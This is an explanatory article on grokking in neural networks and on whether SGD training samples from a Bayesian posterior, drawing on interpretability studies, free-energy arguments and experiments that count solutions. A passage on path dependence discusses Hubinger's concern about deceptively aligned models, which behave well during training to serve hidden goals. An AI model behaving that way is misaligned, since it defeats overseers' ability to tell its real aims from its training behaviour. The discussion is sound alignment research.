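# Grokking as evidence on whether neural network training samples from a Bayesian posterior

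## What grokking is, and what it means to sample from a posterior

Grokking sometimes happens when people train a neural network for much longer than seems useful. The network first fits its training examples perfectly but gets almost every new example wrong. Its accuracy on new examples stays near chance for a long time, then climbs to nearly 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the pattern in *Grokking*.

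Grokking has since become a test case for a theory of why neural networks generalise at all. A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts the weights at random values and changes them in small steps that tend to lower the error on the training examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates each step from a random batch of examples. A large network can represent a vast number of functions that fit the same training data, and most of them are useless on other data. According to the theory, the probability that SGD finds a given one of these functions is roughly its Bayesian posterior probability. Grokking is hard to reconcile with this theory because a single run on a single data set passes through two functions that fit the training data, first one that generalises poorly and then one that generalises well.

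### A table with half the cells missing

In Power and colleagues' experiments, a network had to fill in a table, such as one for division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. Each pair of numbers has one answer, and the network trains on some of the cells and is tested on the rest. Each number appears as its own arbitrary symbol, so the network can't see the numbers' digits or order and can learn only from which symbols occur together.

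In their best-known run, a small transformer (two layers, about 400,000 weights) trained on half the table, about 4,650 cells. Its accuracy on those cells came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000, and its accuracy there neared 100% only towards step 1,000,000. The loss on these held-out cells, which penalises confident mistakes, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000.

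The length of the delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network is trained on. Power and colleagues measured the median time to 99% held-out accuracy on a different table, for composing permutations of five objects. When the training set was around 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened that time by 40–50%. Five such cuts would multiply it by between five and eight. The time to fit the training cells hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

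With plenty of data there is little or no grokking. In *Exploring Grokking* (2024), a network trained on 30% of its table fitted the training cells after about 200 steps and reached perfect held-out accuracy at step 9,100. At 45%, training and held-out accuracy rose roughly together, and at 15% the network had still not generalised after 25,000 epochs (passes through the training data). *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of the table for addition modulo 97 because larger fractions remove the delay. So grokking occurs in a middle range, where the data are enough to determine the rule but the network does not learn it right away. Not every table shows such a range in practice. For $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, Power and colleagues got no generalisation within their budget of steps even with 95% of the cells.

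### Inside a network that groks

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered one of these networks, a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and used weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. The network fitted its training pairs early and generalised after roughly 10,000 epochs.

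The algorithm they found turns addition into rotation. The first set of weights places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and represents that angle by its sine and cosine. Call the angles of the two inputs $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The middle of the network combines their sines and cosines through the school identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

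and its partner for the sine. The last set of weights then gives every candidate answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. A single frequency $k$ leaves almost no margin, since the runner-up scores 0.998 against 1. The network adds up five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the five waves all peak together only at the correct sum.

Nanda and colleagues tested this by deleting parts of the network's computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss sharply. Deleting every Fourier component except those for the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise. When they removed the ten directions that carry the algorithm (a sine and a cosine per frequency), the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

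Once the researchers knew the finished algorithm, they could look for traces of it in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before the visible jump. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the output. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when only those five frequencies are removed. A high excluded loss means that the network now depends on the algorithm even for examples it had already memorised.

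These measures divide the run into three phases. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorises: training loss and excluded loss fall together, and the network does not use the five frequencies. A circuit then forms until about epoch 9,400. Training loss and test loss stay flat during this phase, but excluded loss rises, restricted loss begins to fall, and the sum of the squared weights shrinks. The last phase, cleanup, runs to about epoch 14,000. Weight decay removes what is left of the memorising solution, and test loss drops only in this phase. The sudden improvement in grokking therefore comes after most of the generalising solution has slowly formed.

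*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers derive measures of this kind from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nobody could have computed restricted loss at epoch 3,000 without knowing which five frequencies the network would end up using, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes three phases, but one is memorisation and two are generalisation, with weight decay dominant in the last. The paper reports that a network that has memorised $a+b$ gets $b+a$ right when that pair is in the test set, and fails on everything else, so "memorising" does not have to mean a bare lookup table.

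The evidence that structure comes before performance looks solid, and *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives a more extreme case. Its networks trained on modular addition with so many wrong labels that they never generalised and scored 0.40%. The researchers read the phases of the waves off the weights and built an idealised network around them, which scored 95.8%. That score is partly due to the researchers supplying the form of the algorithm, but the phases were already in the weights.

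Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, but Power and colleagues' network grokked in a million-step run that used none.

### From random weights to a probability for each function

Nanda and colleagues' network gives the same answers on the training pairs at epoch 5,000 and epoch 14,000, but quite different answers on other pairs. To determine which of these two functions a Bayesian would expect, we need a probability for each, which we get by counting the weight settings that produce it.

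The smallest useful example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two weights. The network outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > 0$ and 0 otherwise. There are four possible inputs, so a function here is a list of four outputs. We draw both weights at random from the same bell curve centred on zero. The input (0,0) always gives 0. The output for (1,0) depends on the sign of $w_1$, the output for (0,1) on the sign of $w_2$, and the output for (1,1) on the sign of their sum. These three signs divide the plane of possible weights into six wedges, and the infinitely many settings inside each wedge all compute the same function.

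| Weights | Function | Prior | Posterior after (1,1)→1 and (1,0)→1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both positive | 1 if either input is 1 (OR) | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| both negative | always 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| $w_1>0>w_2$, $w_1$ larger in size | copies $x_1$ | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| $w_1>0>w_2$, $w_2$ larger in size | 1 only for (1,0) | 1/8 | 0 |
| $w_2>0>w_1$, $w_2$ larger in size | copies $x_2$ | 1/8 | 0 |
| $w_2>0>w_1$, $w_1$ larger in size | 1 only for (0,1) | 1/8 | 0 |

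The third column is the *prior over functions*. In symbols, if $P_{\text{par}}(\theta)$ is the distribution from which the weights $\theta$ come and $f_\theta$ is the function they compute, then

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[f_\theta = f]\,P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The integral measures the volume of the region that computes $f$, giving more weight to settings that random initialisation is more likely to produce. Even in this toy example, the volumes are unequal. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves more generally that, for a network of this type with $n$ inputs, the number of input patterns that give a 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to $2^n-1$. Very few functions give a 1 for almost no inputs or almost all inputs, so each of those functions gets a large share of the weighted volume.

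In larger networks, random weights produce some functions far more often than others, and the imbalance is much greater than in small ones. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew up to ten billion random weight settings for a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, and counted how often each function appeared. By extrapolating a fitted curve, they estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The exact range is uncertain because ten billion draws can't measure probabilities far below one in ten billion, but some functions were clearly much more likely than others. The frequent functions were simple, in the sense that their outputs compress well.

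Next come the data. The *likelihood* $P(S|f)$ is the probability of the training set $S$ if $f$ is the true function. In the simplest case it is 1 if $f$ gets every training example right and 0 if it does not. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior over functions*,

$$P_B(f|S) = \frac{P(S|f)\,P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Suppose the training set for the toy network consists of two examples, (1,1) and (1,0), both with answer 1. Only OR and "copies $x_1$" survive, with prior shares of 1/4 and 1/8, so $P(S)$ is 3/8 and the posterior is 2/3 against 1/3. On the held-out input (0,1) the two functions disagree, and the data have nothing to say between them. The odds of two to one come entirely from the prior.

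*Rejection sampling* samples this posterior exactly by repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the training set. In the toy example, three draws in eight are kept. The method is infeasible for a real task. If a random network's answers were independent guesses among 97 symbols, about one draw in $10^{9250}$ would fit the half of the table used for training in Power and colleagues' division task. The answers of a real random network are not independent, so the true odds are better by some unknown factor, but anyone who compares training with the posterior on such a task still has to approximate the posterior.

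### The most probable weights, and the most probable function

Training minimises a graded loss, so the all-or-nothing likelihood needs a softer relative. In the set-up of Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the likelihood of the weights $w$ is $e^{-H(w)}$, where $H$ is the summed cross-entropy loss on the training data. With a Gaussian prior on the weights, the *posterior over weights* has a density proportional to $e^{-C(w)}$, where

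$$C(w) = H(w) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The second term is the usual penalty on squared weights, which gives weight decay a Bayesian interpretation. The weight setting with the highest posterior density is the *MAP point* (for maximum a posteriori), where $C$ is lowest. The posterior over functions is a different distribution, which assigns each function $f$ the total posterior probability of all the weight settings that compute it.

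People often confuse these three objects, and the most serious mistake is treating the MAP point as either of the others. Suppose a network has one weight and a cost curve with two valleys. Valley A is narrow, with a minimum cost of 2 and a curvature of $100\gamma$. Valley B is wide, with a minimum cost of 3 and a curvature of $4\gamma$. The MAP point is at the bottom of A. But Smith and Le approximate the total probability in a valley as $\exp\{-(C_0 + \tfrac12\ln(C''/\gamma))\}$, where $C_0$ is the minimum cost and $C''$ is the curvature there. The expression in parentheses is 4.30 for A and 3.69 for B, so B holds about 65% of the probability. If weights in the two valleys compute different functions, the MAP point therefore computes the less probable one.

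Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, show the same split in a model with two parameters, which set the heights of two fixed bell curves. The parameters with the highest density give a visibly different curve from the function with the highest density. They also show that one can rewrite any model, without changing what it can compute, so that any weight setting you like becomes the MAP point. Relabelling the axes squeezes or stretches the density. It cannot change how much probability a region holds. (For functions with real-valued outputs, the posterior over functions is itself a density and has troubles of its own. A finite list of labels, as in the toy, avoids them.)

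### Free energy

The quantity in the exponent above, 4.30 or 3.69, is a *free energy*. For a region $R$ of weight space, with prior density $\varphi$ and average loss $L_n$ over $n$ training examples, it is

$$F(R) = -\ln \int_R e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

A region's share of the posterior is proportional to $e^{-F(R)}$, so lower free energy means more probability. A region can have lower free energy by fitting the data better or by being bigger. For weight space as a whole, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) writes the free energy as an exact sum of the expected training loss under the posterior and the divergence of the posterior from the prior. The divergence accounts for volume, since it grows as the data confine the weights to a smaller part of what the prior allowed. In the two-weight toy, both surviving functions fit the data perfectly,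 so their free energies differ only because of volume. OR has a free energy of $\ln 4$ and "copies $x_1$" has $\ln 8$, and the difference of $\ln 2$ gives the same two-to-one odds as before.

When the number of training examples $n$ is large, the free energy of a region is approximately $nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\ln n$, where $w^*$ is the best setting in the region and $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, describes how quickly the volume of settings nearly as good as $w^*$ shrinks as the allowed difference in fit narrows. The first term grows in proportion to $n$ and the second much more slowly. A big region with a slightly worse fit can therefore hold most of the posterior when $n is small and lose it when $n$ is large. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) calls such a switch a Bayesian transition, and *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes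 the posterior as jumping from one region to another at a critical $n$. This does not directly describe grokking, because the number of training steps grows during a grokking run while $n$ stays fixed.

### A process that samples, and the claim about SGD

Something that moves step by step can also sample a posterior. *Langevin dynamics* is gradient descent with Gaussian noise in every step, of equal strength in all directions:

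$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla C(w) + \eta(t),$$

where the noise $\eta$ has variance proportional to a temperature $T$. In the long run, the probability of finding the process at $w$ is proportional to $e^{-C(w)/T}$, and at $T=1$ this is exactly the posterior over weights. Run it on the two valleys and it ends up spending about 65% of its time in B, wherever it started. The theorem is about the limit of infinite time, though, and a process that starts in A may stay there for as long as anyone cares to watch.

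SGD looks similar because its random batches also add noise to the gradient. Smith and Le use this similarity, but they note that the batch noise varies in strength by direction and changes as the weights move. The theorem therefore doesn't carry over to SGD, so experiments have to test whether SGD samples a posterior anyway.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, put the claim in a form that one can test. Fix a training set $S$ and a test set, and let a function $f$ be a list of labels for both. Start the network at random weights, run SGD until the first epoch with no classification errors on $S$, stop, and write down which labels the network gives on the test set. Do this many times from new random weights. The frequency with which $f$ comes up estimates $P_{\text{SGD}}(f|S)$, and the claim is

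$$P_{\text{SGD}}(f|S) \approx P_B(f|S).$$

They compared the two sides on several image and text classifiers. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) use the same picture to predict the output of SGD-trained networks on Boolean functions.

The claim is about functions, which makes it weaker than a claim about weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier made an assumption about weights, that SGD samples the region of zero training error close to uniformly. In the two-weight toy, a training method that always returned a weight vector of length exactly 1, at a random angle within the two surviving wedges, would sample functions exactly from the posterior even though its distribution over weights would be completely wrong.

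The claim that training samples from a posterior can refer to networks at the first epoch without errors, which is the *first-fit claim*. The *long-run claim* is that networks approach a posterior if they are trained for long enough, as Langevin dynamics does. On most tasks people do not need to say which claim they mean, but they do for Power and colleagues' division run, where the network first fits the training data before step 1,000 and reaches the generalising solution close to step 1,000,000.

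## Why grokking has been read both against and for the sampling claim

Some people cite grokking as evidence that SGD does not sample from a posterior, and others cite it as evidence that SGD roughly does. The argument against sampling is a short dilemma in the comments under Rohin Shah's *Building agents that know how to experiment* (2021), an issue of the Alignment Newsletter that summarised Power and colleagues' paper. The argument for it comes from Evan Hubinger, who listed grokking alongside the results of Mingard and colleagues in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). Both arguments are informal and skip an important step.

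### The dilemma

The commenter interprets the sampling claim to mean that SGD on large networks is a faster approximation of rejection sampling. A circuit here is a group of weights that together carry out one computation.

1. The circuit that computes the rule is either simpler than the memorising circuit or it isn't.
2. If it is simpler, a rejection sampler would reach it before the memorising circuit. Networks that grok memorise first.
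3. If it isn't simpler, a rejection sampler would stumble on it at some point and go straight back to the memorising circuit. Networks that grok stay with the rule.
4. So in both cases SGD does something that a rejection sampler would not do.

The commenter raised this as a question and then offered a possible answer. The argument looks valid, but it depends on what "simpler" means.

### One simple table against a great many complicated ones

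The probability that a rejection sampler returns the addition table depends on how that table's prior mass compares with the combined mass of the many memorising tables. A natural reading of grokking is that the simpler function has more prior mass, so random weights would produce the addition table more often than any particular memorising table. Even then, the memorising tables together could have more mass than the addition table.

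Nanda and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113, with 30% of the pairs in the training set. This leaves about 8,938 held-out pairs, each of which could have any of 113 labels. So about $113^{8938}$, or $2^{60{,}960}$, complete tables agree with the training data, including exactly one correct table.

To see how a posterior handles this, suppose that the addition table has prior mass $2^{-10{,}000}$ and that the rest of the prior is spread evenly over all the other tables. Each of the others then has a mass of about $2^{-87{,}087}$, so addition is simpler than any of them by an enormous factor. Now train on $m$ pairs. Addition gets all of them right and keeps its whole mass. Of the other tables, a fraction $113^{-m}$ survives. Since $\log_2 113 \approx 6.82$, the odds in favour of addition are

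$$\frac{2^{-10{,}000}}{113^{-m}} \approx 2^{\,6.82m - 10{,}000}.$$

The odds are even at about 1,466 pairs, which is 11.5% of the table.

| Training pairs | Posterior probability of the addition table |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about $2^{-3{,}180}$ |
| 1,465 | 0.3% |
| 1,466 | 25% |
| 1,467 | 97% |
| 3,831 (30% of the table) | all but about $2^{-16{,}128}$ |

With 1,000 training pairs, the dilemma's second step is false, because a rejection sampler would almost always return a memorising table even though the rule is far simpler than any such table. With 3,831 pairs, the step is true by a huge margin. Which function the sampler returns therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on simplicity.

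The prior mass of $2^{-10{,}000}$ is made up, and nobody knows the real figure. The assumption that the rest of the prior is spread evenly over the other tables is surely wrong for real networks. For example, a network that has memorised $a+b$ may also get $b+a$ right. If the rest of the prior covered only tables with that symmetry, a training pair would rule nothing out when its mirror image was already in the training set, and the odds would start to favour addition at about 1,560 random pairs instead of 1,466. Other priors could move the threshold much further, in either direction, depending on how much mass they put on tables that fit the training pairs and fail elsewhere. Tables that differ from addition in only a few cells would fit the training pairs for longer, but they would also score well on held-out pairs, so nobody would call them memorising.

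### A critical amount of data, but no delay

The toy posterior goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success within three examples. The resulting curve looks like a grokking curve, but its horizontal axis is the number of training pairs, which stays fixed during a grokking run.

With the training set fixed, the posterior is fixed, and a rejection sampler's draws are independent, so each accepted draw has the same probability $p$ of being the addition table. If $p$ is 99%, the first accepted draw is very probably the addition table. If $p$ is 1%, the sampler produces the addition table about once in a hundred accepted draws and is very likely to produce a memorising table right afterwards. No value of $p$ makes it likely that a long run of memorising tables will be followed by a long run of addition tables. The probability of ten memorising draws and then ten correct ones is $(1-p)^{10}p^{10}$,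 which is at most $4^{-10}$, or about one in a million. An exact sampler may need an enormous number of draws before it accepts one, but during that wait it has no function that fits the training data, so the wait isn't the plateau seen in grokking.

The dilemma therefore works if we replace "simpler" with "has more posterior mass than all the memorising functions together". Networks that grok drift from one kind of function to another, which repeated draws from a fixed posterior don't do.

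Networks don't grok if they train on too small a share of the table or on too many wrong labels. According to Shah's summary of Power and colleagues, grokking mostly still happened with 1,000 possibly mislabelled examples and mostly stopped at 2,000. A posterior would also stop favouring the rule at some number of wrong labels, because each wrong label requires adding an exception to the rule, and each exception lowers the prior probability. So a posterior can account for much of whether grokking happens, but not for the delay before it does.

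### Three versions of the sampling claim

What the repaired dilemma refutes depends on what one takes the sampling claim to be.

A run that later groks has a memorising solution at the first epoch without training errors. This contradicts the *first-fit claim* only if the posterior favours the rule. With 30% of the pairs in training and the even spread assumed above, it does so if the prior mass of addition is above about $2^{-26{,}128}$. If the prior mass is lower, a Bayesian would expect a memorising solution at first fit, and the claim survives because it makes no prediction about the next 10,000 epochs.

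Grokking bears on the *long-run claim* in the opposite way. If the rule holds most of the posterior mass, the long-run claim predicts late generalisation, and the plateau is just slow convergence. If the memorising functions hold most of the mass, the network has moved from a probable kind of function to an improbable one and settled there. That counts against the long-run claim unless the network would eventually go back, which would take a longer run to find out.

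If both claims refer to the same posterior, grokking contradicts at least one of them, wherever the posterior mass lies. But both could hold if they refer to different posteriors. The posterior that Mingard and colleagues had in mind uses the prior from random initialisation and counts a function as either fitting the data or not. Training for a long time on a graded loss with weight decay would approach a posterior with a different prior and a different likelihood. Anyone who defends the sampling claim this way has to specify which prior applies at which stage of training, which the original slogan did not do.

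A third version, the *time-as-data claim*, is that after $t$ steps the network resembles a draw from the posterior given an amount of data that grows with $t$. The sharp threshold in the toy example then becomes a sharp jump in time. The dilemma doesn't apply to this version, because the effective posterior changes during the run. But a defender of the claim has to explain why more steps on the same pairs should count as more evidence.

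Under the all-or-nothing likelihood, repeated training on the same pairs can't change the odds, because a table that gets 1,000 pairs right still gets them right after the network has seen them a thousand times. A graded likelihood allows some change. To illustrate his own explanation in the newsletter, Shah guessed that the memorising functions that training finds give the right answer a probability of, say, 0.95, while training can easily push the simpler rule to 0.99. Each training pair then favours the rule by a further factor of $0.99/0.95$, or about 0.06 bits. For 1,000 pairs that is about 60 bits, far less than the deficit of 3,180 bits in the toy example. The odds would shift to favour the rule if long training made every pair count 54 times.

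That calculation assumes that the memorising functions stay at 0.95 while the repeats accumulate. A network can usually raise its confidence by scaling up its last layer of weights, which would close the gap. The gap lasts only if something, such as a penalty on large weights, limits the memorising solution's confidence. The time-as-data claim is therefore a hypothesis about a particular loss and a particular constraint, and it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule alone.

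### Ways out of the dilemma

The commenter suggests that Mingard and colleagues could answer the objection by treating small networks as a special case. In a small network, the complicated memorising circuits might have broader basins of attraction (the sets of starting points from which training leads to a given solution) than the simple circuit that implements the rule. SGD would then reach a memorising solution first, wander until it happened to jump to the rule, and stay there.

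This gives up the first-fit claim for small networks and keeps the long-run claim. That is reasonable because the size of a basin and the posterior mass at its bottom are different quantities. Many starting points can lead into a region that holds little of the posterior. This affects SGD, which moves through parameter space from a starting point, but not a rejection sampler, which follows no path.

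The random-jump explanation is less convincing. Nanda and colleagues found that the generalising circuit formed gradually over about 8,000 epochs, without any visible change in held-out loss. *Grokking, memorization, and generalization* (2023), a written discussion, describes a process that fits this better. The gradient has no clear direction towards a circuit until the circuit has partly formed, after which each bit of progress strengthens the gradient towards completing it. The discussion applies the same account to memorising circuits, but each of those is tiny and their effects average out in the training curves. On this account, the generalising solution could have a very large basin and still arrive late, because getting started is the slow part. It therefore doesn't follow that SGD should find the rule first just because a sampler would, but this reply requires accepting that SGD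 isn't sampling during the delay.

Shah's explanation was also about movement. On this account, gradient descent quickly reaches a memorising function, then moves mostly at random until the network comes close to the rule, soon becomes confident and hardly moves again. The network stays with the rule because the loss gradient is almost zero, whether or not the rule holds most of the posterior mass. In Langevin dynamics, by contrast, the noise is equally strong everywhere. A process that loses its noise wherever the loss is tiny will spend more time in those places than their share of the posterior. So if Shah were right, a network could settle on the rule permanently even if the long-run claim were false.

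Shah didn't put much weight on his explanation. He thought its biggest problem was that it suggests making a network larger should mainly help the memorising functions, whereas he expected larger networks to favour the generalising one.

One respondent to the dilemma complained that everyone was taking the claimed equivalence between SGD and rejection sampling too seriously. The respondent quoted Mingard and colleagues' own qualification that the two probabilities agree to first order, on a logarithmic scale, with measurable second-order deviations that depend on the optimiser and its settings. The respondent's example was a nonsense question to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, "how many bonks are in a quoit". The first-order effect is enough to conclude that GPT-3 will probably answer in English words rather than random characters, but second-order effects could determine whether it invents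 a number of bonks or replies that the question is nonsense. The respondent thought that most properties relevant to alignment were of this second sort.

The distinction between first-order and second-order effects is useful but hard to apply to grokking. In the toy example with 30% of the pairs, the posterior gives all the memorising tables together a probability of about $2^{-16{,}128}$, yet SGD at first fit lands on one of them essentially every time. The two probabilities differ by more than 4,800 orders of magnitude, which is too much to count as second-order even on a logarithmic scale. If the rule dominates the posterior, grokking is a first-order failure of the first-fit claim.

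The replier added that grokking is a weird special case, in which about one answer generalises well and has a much higher prior, while everything else is orders of magnitude less likely. The replier therefore saw no reason to expect results from MNIST (a standard set of images of handwritten digits) to carry over. This is a sensible limit on the first-fit claim. But "everything else" could mean each other function separately or all of them together, the same ambiguity that spoiled the original dilemma. In the toy example, addition is about $2^{77{,}087}$ times as probable as any other single table, yet the other tables are together more probable than addition when there are only 1,000 training pairs. If the replier meant each function separately, SGD may have been sampling correctly all along, and grokking wouldn't be an exception at first fit.

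### Grokking as evidence of low path dependence

*Path dependence* is the degree to which the final network depends on the course of training, and not only on the data, the architecture and the prior. Hubinger described two extremes: high path dependence, where different training runs can converge to very different models, and low path dependence, where similar training processes reach essentially the same simple solution regardless of what happened early on.

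He needed the distinction for a question about deceptively aligned models, which behave well in training because good behaviour serves some other goal of theirs. Such a model looks the same in training as one that has the intended goal, so the training data can't determine which of the two appears, just as the training pairs can't determine whether a network finds the memorising or the generalising solution. The outcome depends entirely on the biases of the training process.

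Hubinger cited two kinds of evidence for high path dependence. Copies of the language model BERT, trained further on exactly the same data, sometimes generalised in completely different ways, and the same reinforcement learning set-up sometimes succeeds and sometimes learns almost nothing. He cited grokking as evidence for low path dependence. The network learns "a bunch of random stuff" for a very long time and then converges to the exact algorithm, so what happened in the meantime apparently didn't matter. He also cited results from Mingard and colleagues, which suggest that a Gaussian prior on the weights explains most of the bias in deep learning. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but said both were realistic possibilities.

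Mingard and colleagues' results concern networks when they first fit their training data, while the convergence Hubinger had in mind happens long afterwards. Grokking supports low path dependence only for networks trained far past the first fit, so at most it supports the long-run claim. The gap between first fit and convergence also matters to anyone who evaluates a network partway through training.

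Low path dependence and posterior sampling are also separate properties. In the two-weight network of the previous section, a rejection sampler would return OR on some runs and "copies $x_1$" on others, even though it has no training path. Variation between runs, like that among the copies of BERT, could therefore come from either path dependence or sampling from a broad posterior. Conversely, a training method that returned OR every time would show no variation but would still have the wrong distribution. If networks that grok all learn the rule, the prior over functions may be the reason, but a preference in the training method would produce the same agreement. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, proposed that gradient descent has such a preference, for general circuits.

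The agreement is also less complete than Hubinger's description suggests. According to Shah's summary, grokking is quite sensitive to training settings, and the learning rate (the size of the steps) can vary over only about one order of magnitude. Changing the learning rate alters the course of training but not the data, the architecture or the initial weights, so the course does matter within any practical training budget. What the networks learn internally isn't fixed in advance either. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant modulo 113 leaves the addition table intact and turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another. Random initial weights favour no number over any other, so none of the 56 distinct frequencies has an advantage before the weights and the training pairs are drawn. Different runs can therefore learn the same table by the same general method but use different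 waves.

A bigger limitation is that modular addition has only one right answer. Any two runs that reach 100% on the held-out pairs compute the same function by definition, so their agreement can't show that training would pick the same rule if several rules fitted the data equally well. Hubinger was worried about this situation, since a deceptive model and an honest one both fit the data.

Hubinger allowed for cases between his two extremes, in which similar runs converge to the same place and the early part of a run also predicts that endpoint. Nanda and colleagues' networks look like such a case. The data determine the final table, but the circuit that computes it forms during the plateau, so the long middle stretch of training isn't just a series of random changes that later training undoes.

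## Experiments that sample or count solutions without ordinary training

The informal arguments for and against the sampling claim relied on guesses about how the posterior divides its mass between the rule and the memorising functions. Several groups have tried to measure this division, either by counting the results of a great many training runs or by sampling weights without ordinary training.

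### Counting functions over a million runs

Mingard and colleagues estimated the two sides of the first-fit claim separately. In their main experiment, they trained networks on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The test set had 100 other images, so about $1.3\times10^{30}$ functions fit the training set. They estimated $P_{\text{SGD}}(f|S)$ from a million training runs, each stopped when the network first fit the training set.

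Rejection sampling would never finish on 10,000 images, so they approximated the posterior with a *Gaussian process*. In a very wide network with random weights, each output is the sum of a great many small random contributions, so the outputs for any set of images follow a joint bell curve. The architecture determines its covariances: $K(x,x')$ is large when random networks tend to give similar outputs for $x$ and $x'$. Given training labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, the outputs for the test images again follow a bell curve, with mean and covariance

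$$\mu = K_{ES}(K_{SS}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad \Sigma = K_{EE}-K_{ES}(K_{SS}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}K_{SE}.$$

The subscripts $S$ and $E$ stand for the training and test images, and $\sigma^2$ is the assumed amount of noise in the labels. Mingard and colleagues drew a million sets of outputs from this distribution, kept only their signs, and counted how often each list of labels came up.

For a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, the SGD and posterior estimates of a function's probability typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average posterior probability of a function that fits the training data is about $10^{-30}$, while a function needs a probability of around $10^{-6}$ to turn up in a million samples. Most samples from both methods came from the same tiny group of functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and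 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

The two sides of the comparison also matched, though less closely in places, for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), a recurrent network on film reviews and a fully connected network on 301 ionosphere measurements. The main convolutional and recurrent comparisons used cross-entropy loss. For this loss, the paper assumes an all-or-nothing likelihood, which it describes as a low-temperature version of cross-entropy, and needs a further approximation to compute the posterior. All these experiments use the Gaussian prior from random initialisation, in the limit of infinite width.

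The choice of optimiser shifted the distribution a little. Adam and Adagrad, two variants of SGD that adapt the step size for each weight, produced very similar distributions. RMSprop and Adadelta also resembled each other but differed noticeably from Adam and Adagrad. With Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and then quadrupling the learning rate reduced it to 2.14%. These differences are far too small to explain a network that performs at chance on held-out data when the posterior favours the right answer.

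### After the first fit, and with wrong labels

The main comparison tests only the first-fit claim, but Mingard and colleagues also trained some networks further. They ran Adagrad until 64 epochs had passed without a training error, which is about 20,000 steps at a batch size of 32. Agreement with the posterior was very similar with and without the extra training. But digit classifiers generalise well from the first fit, so this test could have detected a network leaving a good solution but not a late move from a bad solution to a good one.

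Their experiment with wrong labels comes closer to grokking. They replaced 20% of the MNIST training labels with random ones, so that a network had to memorise exceptions as well as learn about digits. The average test error was then 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.80% for the posterior. Training found functions that accounted for 99.3% of the posterior samples, but only 24.3% of the training runs ended at functions that appeared in the posterior sample. So the first-fit claim can fail badly on ordinary images. As in grokking, the trained networks memorised in a way that generalised worse than a typical posterior sample.

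Mingard and colleagues' explanation for the agreement also accounts for this failure. They argue that if the volumes of weights that compute different functions differ by many orders of magnitude, the sizes of their basins of attraction should differ similarly, because nothing else that influences SGD is strong enough to reverse such differences. Wrong labels make the volumes more even, so the other influences matter more. They also compare training to evolution, where a search tends to find common structures first, whether or not those structures would dominate in the long run. They suggest that this analogy may suit their experiments better than Langevin dynamics does, since the experiments stop training when the network first fits the data. Their evidence therefore doesn't depend on SGD reaching equilibrium, but it doesn't support the long-run claim either.

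The Gaussian process would be a poor guide to the posterior for modular addition. If a fully connected network has a separate input unit for each number in each position, the covariance between two pairs depends only on how many numbers they share in the same position. The pair (3, 5) is as similar to (4, 4), which has the same sum, as to (10, 60), which does not. For a held-out cell, such a posterior can do little more than rule out answers that already occur in the same row or column. Training on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113 leaves about 55 of the 113 answers possible. An infinitely wide network of this kind would therefore memorise even if it sampled its posterior perfectly. A network of ordinary width may have a very different posterior, but finding out requires working with the weights of a finite network.

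### Guess and check

The simplest way to sample solutions without ordinary training is to guess the weights. In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) argue that networks do not need the particular biases of gradient descent to generalise. They first show that bad solutions exist. In a small example, they deliberately trained networks to fit 11 points correctly and get five test points wrong, and the networks did both. Ordinary training does not end up at such solutions.

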